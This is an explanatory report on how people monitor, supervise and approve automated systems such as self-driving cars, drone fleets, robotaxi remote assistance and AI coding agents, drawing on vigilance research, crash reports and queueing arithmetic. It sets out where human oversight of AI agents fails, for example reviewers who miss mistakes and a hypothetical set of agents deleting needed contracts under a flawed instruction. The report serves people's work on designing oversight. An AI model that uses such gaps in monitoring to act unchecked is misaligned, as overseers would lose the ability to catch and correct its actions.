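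Twenty-four adults had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and manage fuel tanks while software monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The software fixed most of them, and the participants, who knew it was imperfect, had ten seconds to fix any it missed. In one group, the software consistently fixed 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

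After 40 minutes, the people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. The people whose automation had constant reliability stayed at a low level. The gap between the groups was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later ten-minute block. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

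Whether the constant software fixed 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. At least within that range, the harm came from its consistency. But even the better version missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable in a system that drives a car. The experiment can't show how people behave when failures are months apart.

In the 1993 paper, people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) likewise conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Mackworth's participants got worse even with only one task, but the findings are compatible because the gauge failures were frequent and the sessions short. A test driver can suffer from both problems, since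 the watch is long and a phone is within reach.

The kind of help automation gives also matters. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments, using the four functions in the scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. When the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A display that highlights a pedestrian leaves the driver to decide what to do, while a car that also steers and brakes takes over the part of the job that kept the driver involved. Eighteen experiments with different tasks are limited evidence for where that boundary lies, but the overall trade-off fits the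 other evidence well.

### How much does a more reliable system help?

Suppose a company makes dangerous failures in its driving software a hundred times rarer, and its test drivers become less watchful as a result.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| Uncaught failures | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 20,000 hours |

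The driver used to miss one failure in ten and now misses one in two, a fivefold increase, so a hundredfold drop in failures reduces uncaught failures only twentyfold.

The new software is still much safer. In this example it would be safer even if the driver slept, because the miss rate can rise only from 10 to 100 percent, a factor of ten, while failures have become a hundred times rarer. The result can reverse when the monitor starts out very good and the software improves less. If the driver catches 99 percent of the old software's failures, one gets through in 10,000 hours. If the new software fails once in 1,000 hours and the driver catches only 50 percent of its failures, one gets through in 2,000 hours. Uncaught failures are then five times as frequent, even though the software fails a tenth as often.

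A safety argument that applies the old catch rate to the new software would therefore be too optimistic. Ordinary driving would take years to reveal the error, because at one failure per 10,000 hours, a driver who works 2,000 hours a year encounters one failure every five years on average.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of this in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues that automation removes the easy parts of a job and makes the hard parts harder, because designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

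Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge concludes that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Watching for unlikely abnormalities is therefore "humanly impossible" and must be left to alarms, but the operator then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

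"Impossible" overstates the evidence. Mackworth's observers missed more signals after half an hour, but they still detected some. The difference between doing worse and failing completely may not matter much, though, for a safety argument that needs a catch rate of 99 percent.

An operator who controls a process by hand knows its current state and where it is heading, but this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge reports that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to act without this knowledge. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could, which is why Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully.

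Acting correctly takes practice, which automation removes. A formerly skilled operator who has only watched for years may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from their own clumsy response. The most reliable systems give people the least practice, so they may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Automated cars could come to rely in the same way on skills people learned by driving manually.

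If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people do, no person can verify those decisions as the computer makes them. A monitor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

That objection applies to some machine learning systems much more than to others. A driver can't check a neural network's calculations, but doesn't need to in order to see that the car is heading for a pedestrian. A person watching an agent rewrite thousands of lines of code has no such simple test, and so faces nearly the full difficulty Bainbridge describes, even with perfect attention.

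### The crash in Tempe

The National Academies describe the fatal 2018 Uber crash as a case of faulty perception software. The 2019 accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also covers the human's part in the crash.

The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a test route. It approached the site at 45 mph (72 km/h), after dark, on a lit road. Its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. Every time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

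The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the software's limits could no longer avoid the collision, so the car sounded an alert and only began to slow gently. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control, and the design left emergencies to the driver.

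The driver was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She had looked towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Of the steps that determine the catch rate, the attempt failed at noticing, and the later steps hardly mattered. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This is consistent with a rough calculation that a driver travelling at 72 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop.

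The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and failure to counter complacency. Uber had in effect assumed a high catch rate, but a few months before the crash it went from two people in each test car to one, removing someone who might have helped catch failures. A camera was filming the driver, but managers seldom reviewed the footage, which could have shown them whether she was paying attention.

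### Drivers who may look away until the car asks

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 80 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster when the situation was urgent.

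Some drivers take much longer than average to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers in a simulator do this at their own pace, without an emergency, and they took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Having hands on the wheel also doesn't mean a driver is in control, if Bainbridge is right about how long it takes to understand a situation.

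Most of these studies measure response time from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. This suits Level 3, where drivers may look away until they get an alert. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the car normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after the alert before it begins to stop by itself, which gives the driver time to take over. A Level 2 driver or a test driver is not guaranteed a warning, so their response time starts when the hazard appears and includes the time it takes to notice it. The 2.7-second figure does not apply to them because it leaves out noticing the hazard, which is the hardest step.

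Level 3 has its own weakness, since the car must detect when the driver needs to take over. But people can do the driver's task reasonably well, because they have to respond to a clear alert rather than notice a subtle problem during hours of ordinary driving.

### Cars, robotaxis and AI agents in use

Evidence from ordinary roads suggests that many drivers of partly automated cars don't keep watching the road. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which the car hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Thirteen were fatal. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, into reports that Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. One question was whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in.

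These cases show that drivers sometimes miss failures, but not how often, because nobody reports the failures that drivers catch. Some of the drivers may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to do.

Robotaxi companies have better records because their cars log every intervention. But the logs are an imperfect record of failures, because a test driver may take over when the car would have coped, and a near miss that neither the driver nor the software noticed may leave no trace. Where the monitor sits also matters. When Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals. A monitor in that seat may notice a failure as quickly as a driver would, but has fewer ways to correct it.

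People who watch software agents face the same problem, with time pressure that varies by task. A bad plan may take minutes to unfold, but a deleted file is gone before anyone has read that the agent deleted it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared new and experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

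Experience seems to turn approvers into monitors. People who have learned where an agent goes wrong may watch those places and ignore the rest, so this change isn't necessarily complacency. Some interruptions just redirect the work, though, and the interruption figures don't include harmful actions that users never noticed.

### What helps a monitor

*Driver-monitoring cameras* track the driver's gaze and can sound a warning when it leaves the road for too long. They directly address the decisive failure in Tempe and are much better than checking for hands on the wheel. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. In just over 12,000 miles, they set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over the month they learned the timing of the warnings and fitted other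 activities in between.

A camera that tracks a driver's gaze is a stricter check on attention than a steering-wheel sensor, but it can't measure whether the driver understands what is in front of them. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet more than a quarter still crashed. A camera is therefore worth having, as long as someone acts on what it records and nobody assumes that a driver who watches the road will catch most failures.

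*Shorter watches* have better support than most remedies. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. Soldiers on simulated sentry duty became slower to detect targets over three hours, and the researchers recommended watches of an hour or less. But much of the decline occurs within the first half hour, so drivers who change every hour also need short breaks. Sleep matters at least as much. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100 percent after 6 hours without sleep to 70 percent after 66 hours.

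*A second person* helps less in experiments than a simple calculation suggests. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 percent. In practice, the same dull road can make both less attentive, and each may rely on the other. The National Academies chapter found the evidence too mixed to recommend the practice strongly. Some teams did better than individuals, others did no better, and in at least one experiment they did worse. In one study, a companion helped only if the companion could see how well the monitor was doing. That suggests giving the second person in a test car the explicit job of checking on the driver. The experiments are old and mostly used simple displays, so they don't show that Uber was right to remove its second person, but they do show that putting one back would not reduce misses as much as the calculation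 suggests.

*Planted test failures* are the only one of these remedies that also measures the catch rate. Simulators, or realistic but harmless entries in an agent's activity log, can present failures far more often than they really occur. The evidence on rare targets supports this approach, because people detect more signals when signals are more frequent, and those who train with frequent signals also do better afterwards, whatever the later frequency. Planted failures also make feedback possible, because the tester knows the right answer. Feedback usually helps, although one study in 2023 found that visual feedback slowed people's responses.

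Bainbridge objects that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in it. She cites an experiment in which computer help made overall performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. In the flight simulator experiments, though, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures. For vehicles, artificial failures should be confined to simulators and closed tracks, because no company should make a car swerve at a real pedestrian. Monitors are also less likely to distrust the system if they know that some failures are tests and learn afterwards which ones.

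If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted failures, the true detection rate for failures of that kind could plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent. The rate for real failures may well be lower, because testers can plant only the failures they have thought of, and monitors who expect tests watch more closely.

Another option is to hand the task back to the person now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency, and Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in each shift to preserve skill. Scheduling this is easy for a test driver. An agent's user could also do some of the tasks by hand, although people usually adopt an agent to avoid doing them.

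Alertness doesn't help when a failure develops faster than a person can respond. For failures that take only a few seconds and give no earlier warning, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

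## Supervisors who set goals for many systems at once

A supervisor of eight warehouse robots gives each one a goal and checks on it only at intervals, so the decline in attention over a long watch matters less than it does for a monitor. Timing matters more, because the supervisor has to be free when a robot needs help, and the robot must be unable to do serious harm before the supervisor gets to it. The goal also has to be right, because a robot with the wrong goal may never ask for help.

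### Neglect time and interaction time

*Fan-out* is the number of systems one person can supervise before performance falls below a set standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot goes through a cycle of length *NT* + *IT* and occupies the person for *IT* of it, so one robot takes up this share of the person's time:

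attention demand = *IT* / (*NT* + *IT*).

The number of robots that would fill the person's time completely is the inverse:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for 12 minutes, then needs 3 minutes of help. Each robot takes a fifth of the supervisor's time, so one supervisor can handle at most five robots, a fan-out of 5. With five robots the supervisor is always busy, and the arrangement works only if the robots stop one after another. If all five stop together, the last one waits 12 minutes for help.

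Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unaided for a long time, but writing the instructions could take the person more time than the robot saves. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Fan-out then rises even though each robot gets less done.

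The choice of "set standard" matters in a safety argument. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring how fast a robot is approaching its target, and they warn that a robot can score well on this while it drives into a dead end. A robot that damages things as it speeds toward its target would also still be within its neglect time. Safety depends on how long a robot runs before its first dangerous failure, and the short runs matter more than the average. If a robot usually runs safely for 12 minutes but sometimes fails after one, a supervisor who visits every 12 minutes can arrive 11 minutes after the failure.

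The formula also assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this for drones. A drone may have to wait because the supervisor is helping another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. It also waits while the supervisor works out what to do, but they count that as interaction time. Adding the other two kinds of waiting (*WT*) gives

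fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If the delivery robot typically waits 3 minutes for attention, its fan-out falls from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

The new formula counts waiting as time the supervisor spends, even though a supervisor who hasn't noticed a stopped robot is spending no time on it. But Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, and it is a more realistic one. They also cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Applying that 70 percent limit to the delivery robots would allow 3.5 robots, so in practice three again.

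### How many robots people have managed

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the original idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people raced each other for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were making progress on average. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a path around the obstacles within its sensor range.

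| Robot | Fan-out, obstacles in 35% of the maze | Fan-out, obstacles in 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off them | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans around them | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better robots let people run more of them, but the surroundings mattered almost as much. The denser maze cut the best robot's fan-out by 44 percent, so a company that moves its robots to a more difficult site can't assume its old staffing ratio will still work. Fan-out also fell, from 2.5 to 0.9, when Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robot. At 0.9, people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

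These numbers are probably close to the best people can do. In earlier trials without races, some paid participants made little effort, and fan-out was often low even though the videos showed that they could have managed more robots. The simulated robots also never crashed. A supervisor working with real machines late in a long shift will probably manage fewer.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck. The measured times were much longer than users actually left the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with harder ones. So users' trust can limit fan-out even when the robot could safely work alone for longer.

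Switching between robots also takes effort. Before solving a robot's problem, the person has to pick out which robot needs help and remember what it was doing. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster in one test, the number people could keep active fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the estimated effort per interaction fell by 28 percent. This fits the idea that people with fewer robots spend less effort on monitoring and switching, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers calculated effort from the other measurements. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure reorientation directly, but their software could only record when someone selected a drone, not when the person had understood its situation.

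In one experiment, simulated military drones waited longest for help when their supervisor had not noticed a problem. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions. Unexpected events forced them to change their plans 7 times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. On average, a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue behind another and 82 seconds while the supervisor dealt with its problem, but 264 seconds when the supervisor had not noticed the problem. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the planning software.

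Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the supervisor wasn't working on anything else, so the longest delays occurred when the supervisor apparently had time to help. The software tracked mouse clicks, so some supervisors who seemed idle may have been thinking. Even so, a staffing plan based only on how busy people are would not account for this kind of delay at all.

One version of the planning software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and the researchers estimated that they couldn't effectively control even the four they had. Another version armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds. This left people with much less to do, but unnoticed problems still reduced predicted fan-out by 36 percent. Only three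 people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Cummings and Mitchell point out that supervisors can also lose awareness because they have too little to do. Their experiment isn't good evidence for that, because problems generally went unnoticed for longer in the busier session. A half-hour session with four drones may be too eventful for supervisors to get bored.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier simulations in which one person effectively controlled 1 to 12 vehicles. When the vehicles had some help with navigation but the person had to approve important actions, the limit was four or five. The limit reached 8 to 12 only when the automation could act unless someone objected, or needed no human decision. In a separate model of combat drones, the best number was between two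 and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

A large fan-out can mean either that the machines need little help or that people have little chance to give any. The study with 12 vehicles involved missiles, which fly fast and only one way, so a person has little time to do anything beyond choosing targets. Most of the studies also relied on experts' judgement of what counted as acceptable performance, so their limits are hard to compare.

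### Why queues grow suddenly

Suppose one supervisor handles requests in order. They arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and each takes one minute on average, some more and some less. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

wait = handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy.

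| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 80% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |

Going from 50 to 70 percent busy adds 80 seconds to the wait, while going from 90 to 95 percent adds ten minutes. This happens because nobody can save up idle time. A quiet ten minutes does nothing for the supervisor when four requests arrive together later, and someone who is 95 percent busy has only three spare minutes an hour in which to catch up. (The formula exaggerates for a handful of robots, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests.)

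Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. If 70 people take requests from one queue and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the same model gives an average wait of under three seconds instead of nine minutes. A large company can therefore keep its staff busy on an ordinary day without much delay.

The model assumes that requests are independent, but a power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. For example, ten assistants who need 30 seconds per request can handle 20 requests a minute. Normally 14 arrive each minute, so the assistants are busy 70 percent of the time. If the traffic lights fail and 28 requests arrive every minute for half an hour, the backlog grows by 8 a minute to 240, and a new request then waits 12 minutes. Once the lights come back and arrivals return to normal, the assistants need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog. Average demand over the whole day is still only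 about 71 percent of capacity, so a staffing plan based on the average would not reveal the problem.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a surge of requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first but that requests had overloaded the system by evening. Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

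The backlog also affected people outside the company. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that someone may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate problem. A queue that handles requests in order of arrival could easily start with the wrong car.

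Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and after the power cut it began adjusting them to its current scale. It also decided to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Reducing the number of confirmation requests is probably better than adding assistants, since a staff large enough for the busiest evening of the year would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time. But it also removes a check, so Waymo would need good evidence that the cars can handle dark intersections by themselves.

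### What robotaxi companies disclose

Remote assistants are approvers, but fleet supervisors decide how many assistants are on duty and how many cars may be on the road at once. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these arrangements. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies were more open about working conditions. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts for the people who assist the company's driverless trucks. The table combines the companies' letters with the senator's report.

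| Company | One-way communication delay | Shift | Can staff move the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | 12 hours | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
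| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours | At 2 mph, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Not given | No |

Tesla lets staff take direct control only as a last resort, and only when the car is stationary or nearly so. Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

The communication delays look less worrying than the queues. At 50 km/h a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but an assistant who takes four seconds to look and answer adds another 56 metres, and the backlog in San Francisco added minutes. Cars also tend to request help when they are stationary or moving slowly. Delay matters much more when a person steers remotely. The senator's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no research or federal standard sets a delay limit for remote advice. Tesla's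 maximum of 10 mph provides most of the protection, because a car at that speed moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

The shift lengths are harder to judge because the experiments on long watches don't apply directly to people who answer requests. A 12-hour night shift with few requests could still leave assistants tired and with too little to do. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, which seems a sensible precaution. Waymo's assistants can log out when they are tired, and the system passes their work to others. That works on a normal day, but during a surge every assistant who logs out lengthens the queue.

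Zoox has the most relevant safeguard against a surge. It told the senator in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Having fewer robotaxis available limits new demand, but assistants still have to answer the cars already in traffic. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back in waves.

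### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars can tell us

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public staffing figures. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent. A week has 168 hours, so 70 agents on duty make 11,760 agent-hours, and

4,000,000 miles / 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

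The 43 cars are not comparable with the four or five drones in the experiments. Each Waymo agent answers a question and returns to a shared pool, without setting goals for particular cars or keeping track of them. The cars detect when they need help, and many of the 3,000 are parked or charging at any moment.

How busy the agents are depends on how often cars need an answer and how long each answer takes. Waymo says the interactions typically last seconds but hasn't disclosed how many there are. The table shows how busy an average agent would be under different assumptions.

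| Average distance between requests | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 47% | 142% | 283% |
| 5 miles | 19% | 57% | 113% |
| 10 miles | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 50 miles | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Figures above 100 percent are impossible as long-term averages, so if answers took 30 seconds, agents couldn't be answering more than about one request every 2.8 miles. The staffing figures can't narrow the rate much further, because they fit both a fleet whose agents are nearly always idle and one whose agents are close to their limit.

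Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, so a raw count of requests would overstate the human work. The weekly average also hides the busiest hours. If the fleet drives at twice its average rate on a Saturday evening while the number of agents stays the same, each agent covers 680 miles an hour, and every percentage in the table doubles. Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which is the right approach for predictable peaks, but a power cut can cause an unpredictable one. Staffing figures also don't show whether the agents' answers are right. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because an agent gave it the wrong advice.

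The fleet has since grown to 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. To keep February's ratio, Waymo would need 93 to 105 agents on duty. With 70, each would cover 57 to 64 cars. That wouldn't necessarily be worse, because Waymo says software improvements have greatly reduced requests per mile. But expansion has the opposite effect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service reaches 15 US cities, the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. The maze experiments showed how much a more difficult environment can reduce fan-out, so the fleet-wide average could improve even while cars in a new city make far more than their share of the requests.

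### Supervising several AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to people who run several software agents at once. If each agent works on a task for 20 minutes and the programmer then spends 5 minutes checking the result, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. Suppose a better model lets each agent work unaided for 80 minutes and produce four times as much code. If the programmer checks the code as carefully as before, each check takes 20 minutes and the fan-out is still 5. If the programmer keeps each check to 5 minutes, the fan-out rises to 17, but only because each line gets a quarter of the attention.

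When a company reports how many agents each employee supervises, readers learn little about safety unless the company also reports what the employee checks. Interaction time for a software agent is mostly time the supervisor spends reading the agent's work, so it grows with the amount of work. Automated tests can shorten it if they cover the failures that matter.

Switching between agents probably takes a lot of effort too. After an hour with other agents, the programmer has to remember what this one was supposed to do, which approaches it has already tried and why its last change looked odd. We can't estimate how long that takes from the robot experiments, because a supervisor can see a robot's situation in a maze at a glance, unlike the state of a software project. A short note from the agent on what it changed and what it left unfinished should help, but the supervisor then depends on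 the note being accurate.

Problems can also involve several agents at once. If ten agents share a database and it fails, all ten may stop and send the supervisor questions at the same time. Agents can undo each other's work, as when one updates a file that another is reorganising. A supervisor who considers each agent separately may not see where the problem started, as with the robotaxis that blocked one another.

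### When the goal itself is wrong

A supervisor has the most influence before the work begins, and a mistake made then is very hard to catch later. Suppose a manager tells five agents to cut storage costs by deleting every file that nobody has opened for two years. The deleted files include signed contracts, which the company will need only if someone sues. A colleague checks a sample of the deletions but misses the mistake, because each file had gone unopened for two years, as the manager specified.

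The check failed because it compared the agents' work with an instruction that was itself wrong. More checking of the same kind would help little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of tasks contain a dangerous mistake by an agent and another 1 percent have a dangerously wrong goal. A supervisor who catches 95 percent of the agents' mistakes and none of the wrong goals leaves dangerous errors in 1.05 percent of tasks. Raising the catch rate to 99 percent only reduces that to 1.01 percent.

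Limits can be wrong in the same way. A manager who lets each of ten agents spend up to $500 has allowed a total of $5,000, perhaps without intending to. Every purchase is within its limit, so no agent asks for permission and no alarm goes off. Waymo's confirmation checks had a similar flaw, because a rule that was cautious for one car produced a backlog when hundreds of cars followed it at once. Someone who sets limits for many systems also needs to limit the total, whether of money, deleted files or unanswered questions.

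Supervisors often cause trouble by leaving out of their instructions what seems obvious to them. The manager knows that contracts matter and would never have deleted one by hand, but didn't think to write that down. If the agents list what they plan to delete before they start, the manager has a chance to notice the contracts, provided the list is short enough to read. A reviewer who judges the list by why the company keeps its files is more likely to spot them than one who checks it against the instruction. Running one agent on one folder first also limits the damage, because five agents with the same instruction will all make the same mistake.

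Some wrong goals will still get through, so it helps to make their effects reversible. If the agents can only move files to an archive that the company keeps for several years, the manager can recover the contracts when the lawsuit arrives. Giving the agents accounts that can't permanently delete files is safer than instructing them not to. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or firing a weapon, either the goal has to be right the first time or a person has to approve each action.

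## Approvers who answer when the system asks

An approver doesn't have to keep watch, so the strain of long, uneventful hours is less of a problem than it is for a monitor. Safety depends instead on the system detecting its own uncertainty, because a car that makes an error with high confidence won't request help.

Suppose the system flags a share *r* of its dangerous failures, and approvers err on a share *e* of those. The failures that get through are the ones the system didn't flag, plus the flagged ones that approvers got wrong:

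uncaught share = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *e*.

The approver's catch rate is therefore *r* × (1 − *e*), which can't exceed *r* however good the approver is. The table shows this rate for some assumed values.

| Share flagged (*r*) | Approver never errs | Approver errs on 5% | Approver errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 21% |

In the middle row, at a 5 percent approver error rate, the system fails to flag 10 of every 100 dangerous failures, and the approver answers 4 or 5 of the rest wrongly. Halving the approver's errors through better training reduces the uncaught share from 14.5 to about 12 percent, while halving the unflagged failures through better software reduces it to just under 10 percent. If the system already flags 99 percent, most uncaught failures come from the approver's errors, so better training helps more.

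Companies can measure *e* much more easily than *r*. Every question leaves a record that someone can check later, but an unflagged failure may leave no trace unless it hurts somebody. A company could truthfully report that its assistants answer 98 percent of questions correctly without knowing what share of dangerous failures its cars ask about.

The two numbers also affect each other. Software typically asks for help when a confidence score falls below some threshold, and engineers can increase *r* by raising that threshold. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system flags 90 percent of the dangerous actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The approver then sees about 55 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If engineers raise the threshold so that the system flags 99 percent of dangerous actions but also 30 percent of harmless ones, that ratio rises to about 300 to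 one. People miss more targets when targets are rarer, as the baggage-screening experiment found. If this raises the approver's error rate from 5 to 20 percent, the share of dangerous actions that go uncaught rises from 14.5 to 21 percent.

### A school bus in Austin

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that sent an appropriate query and received a wrong answer on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up students on a street with two lanes each way, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

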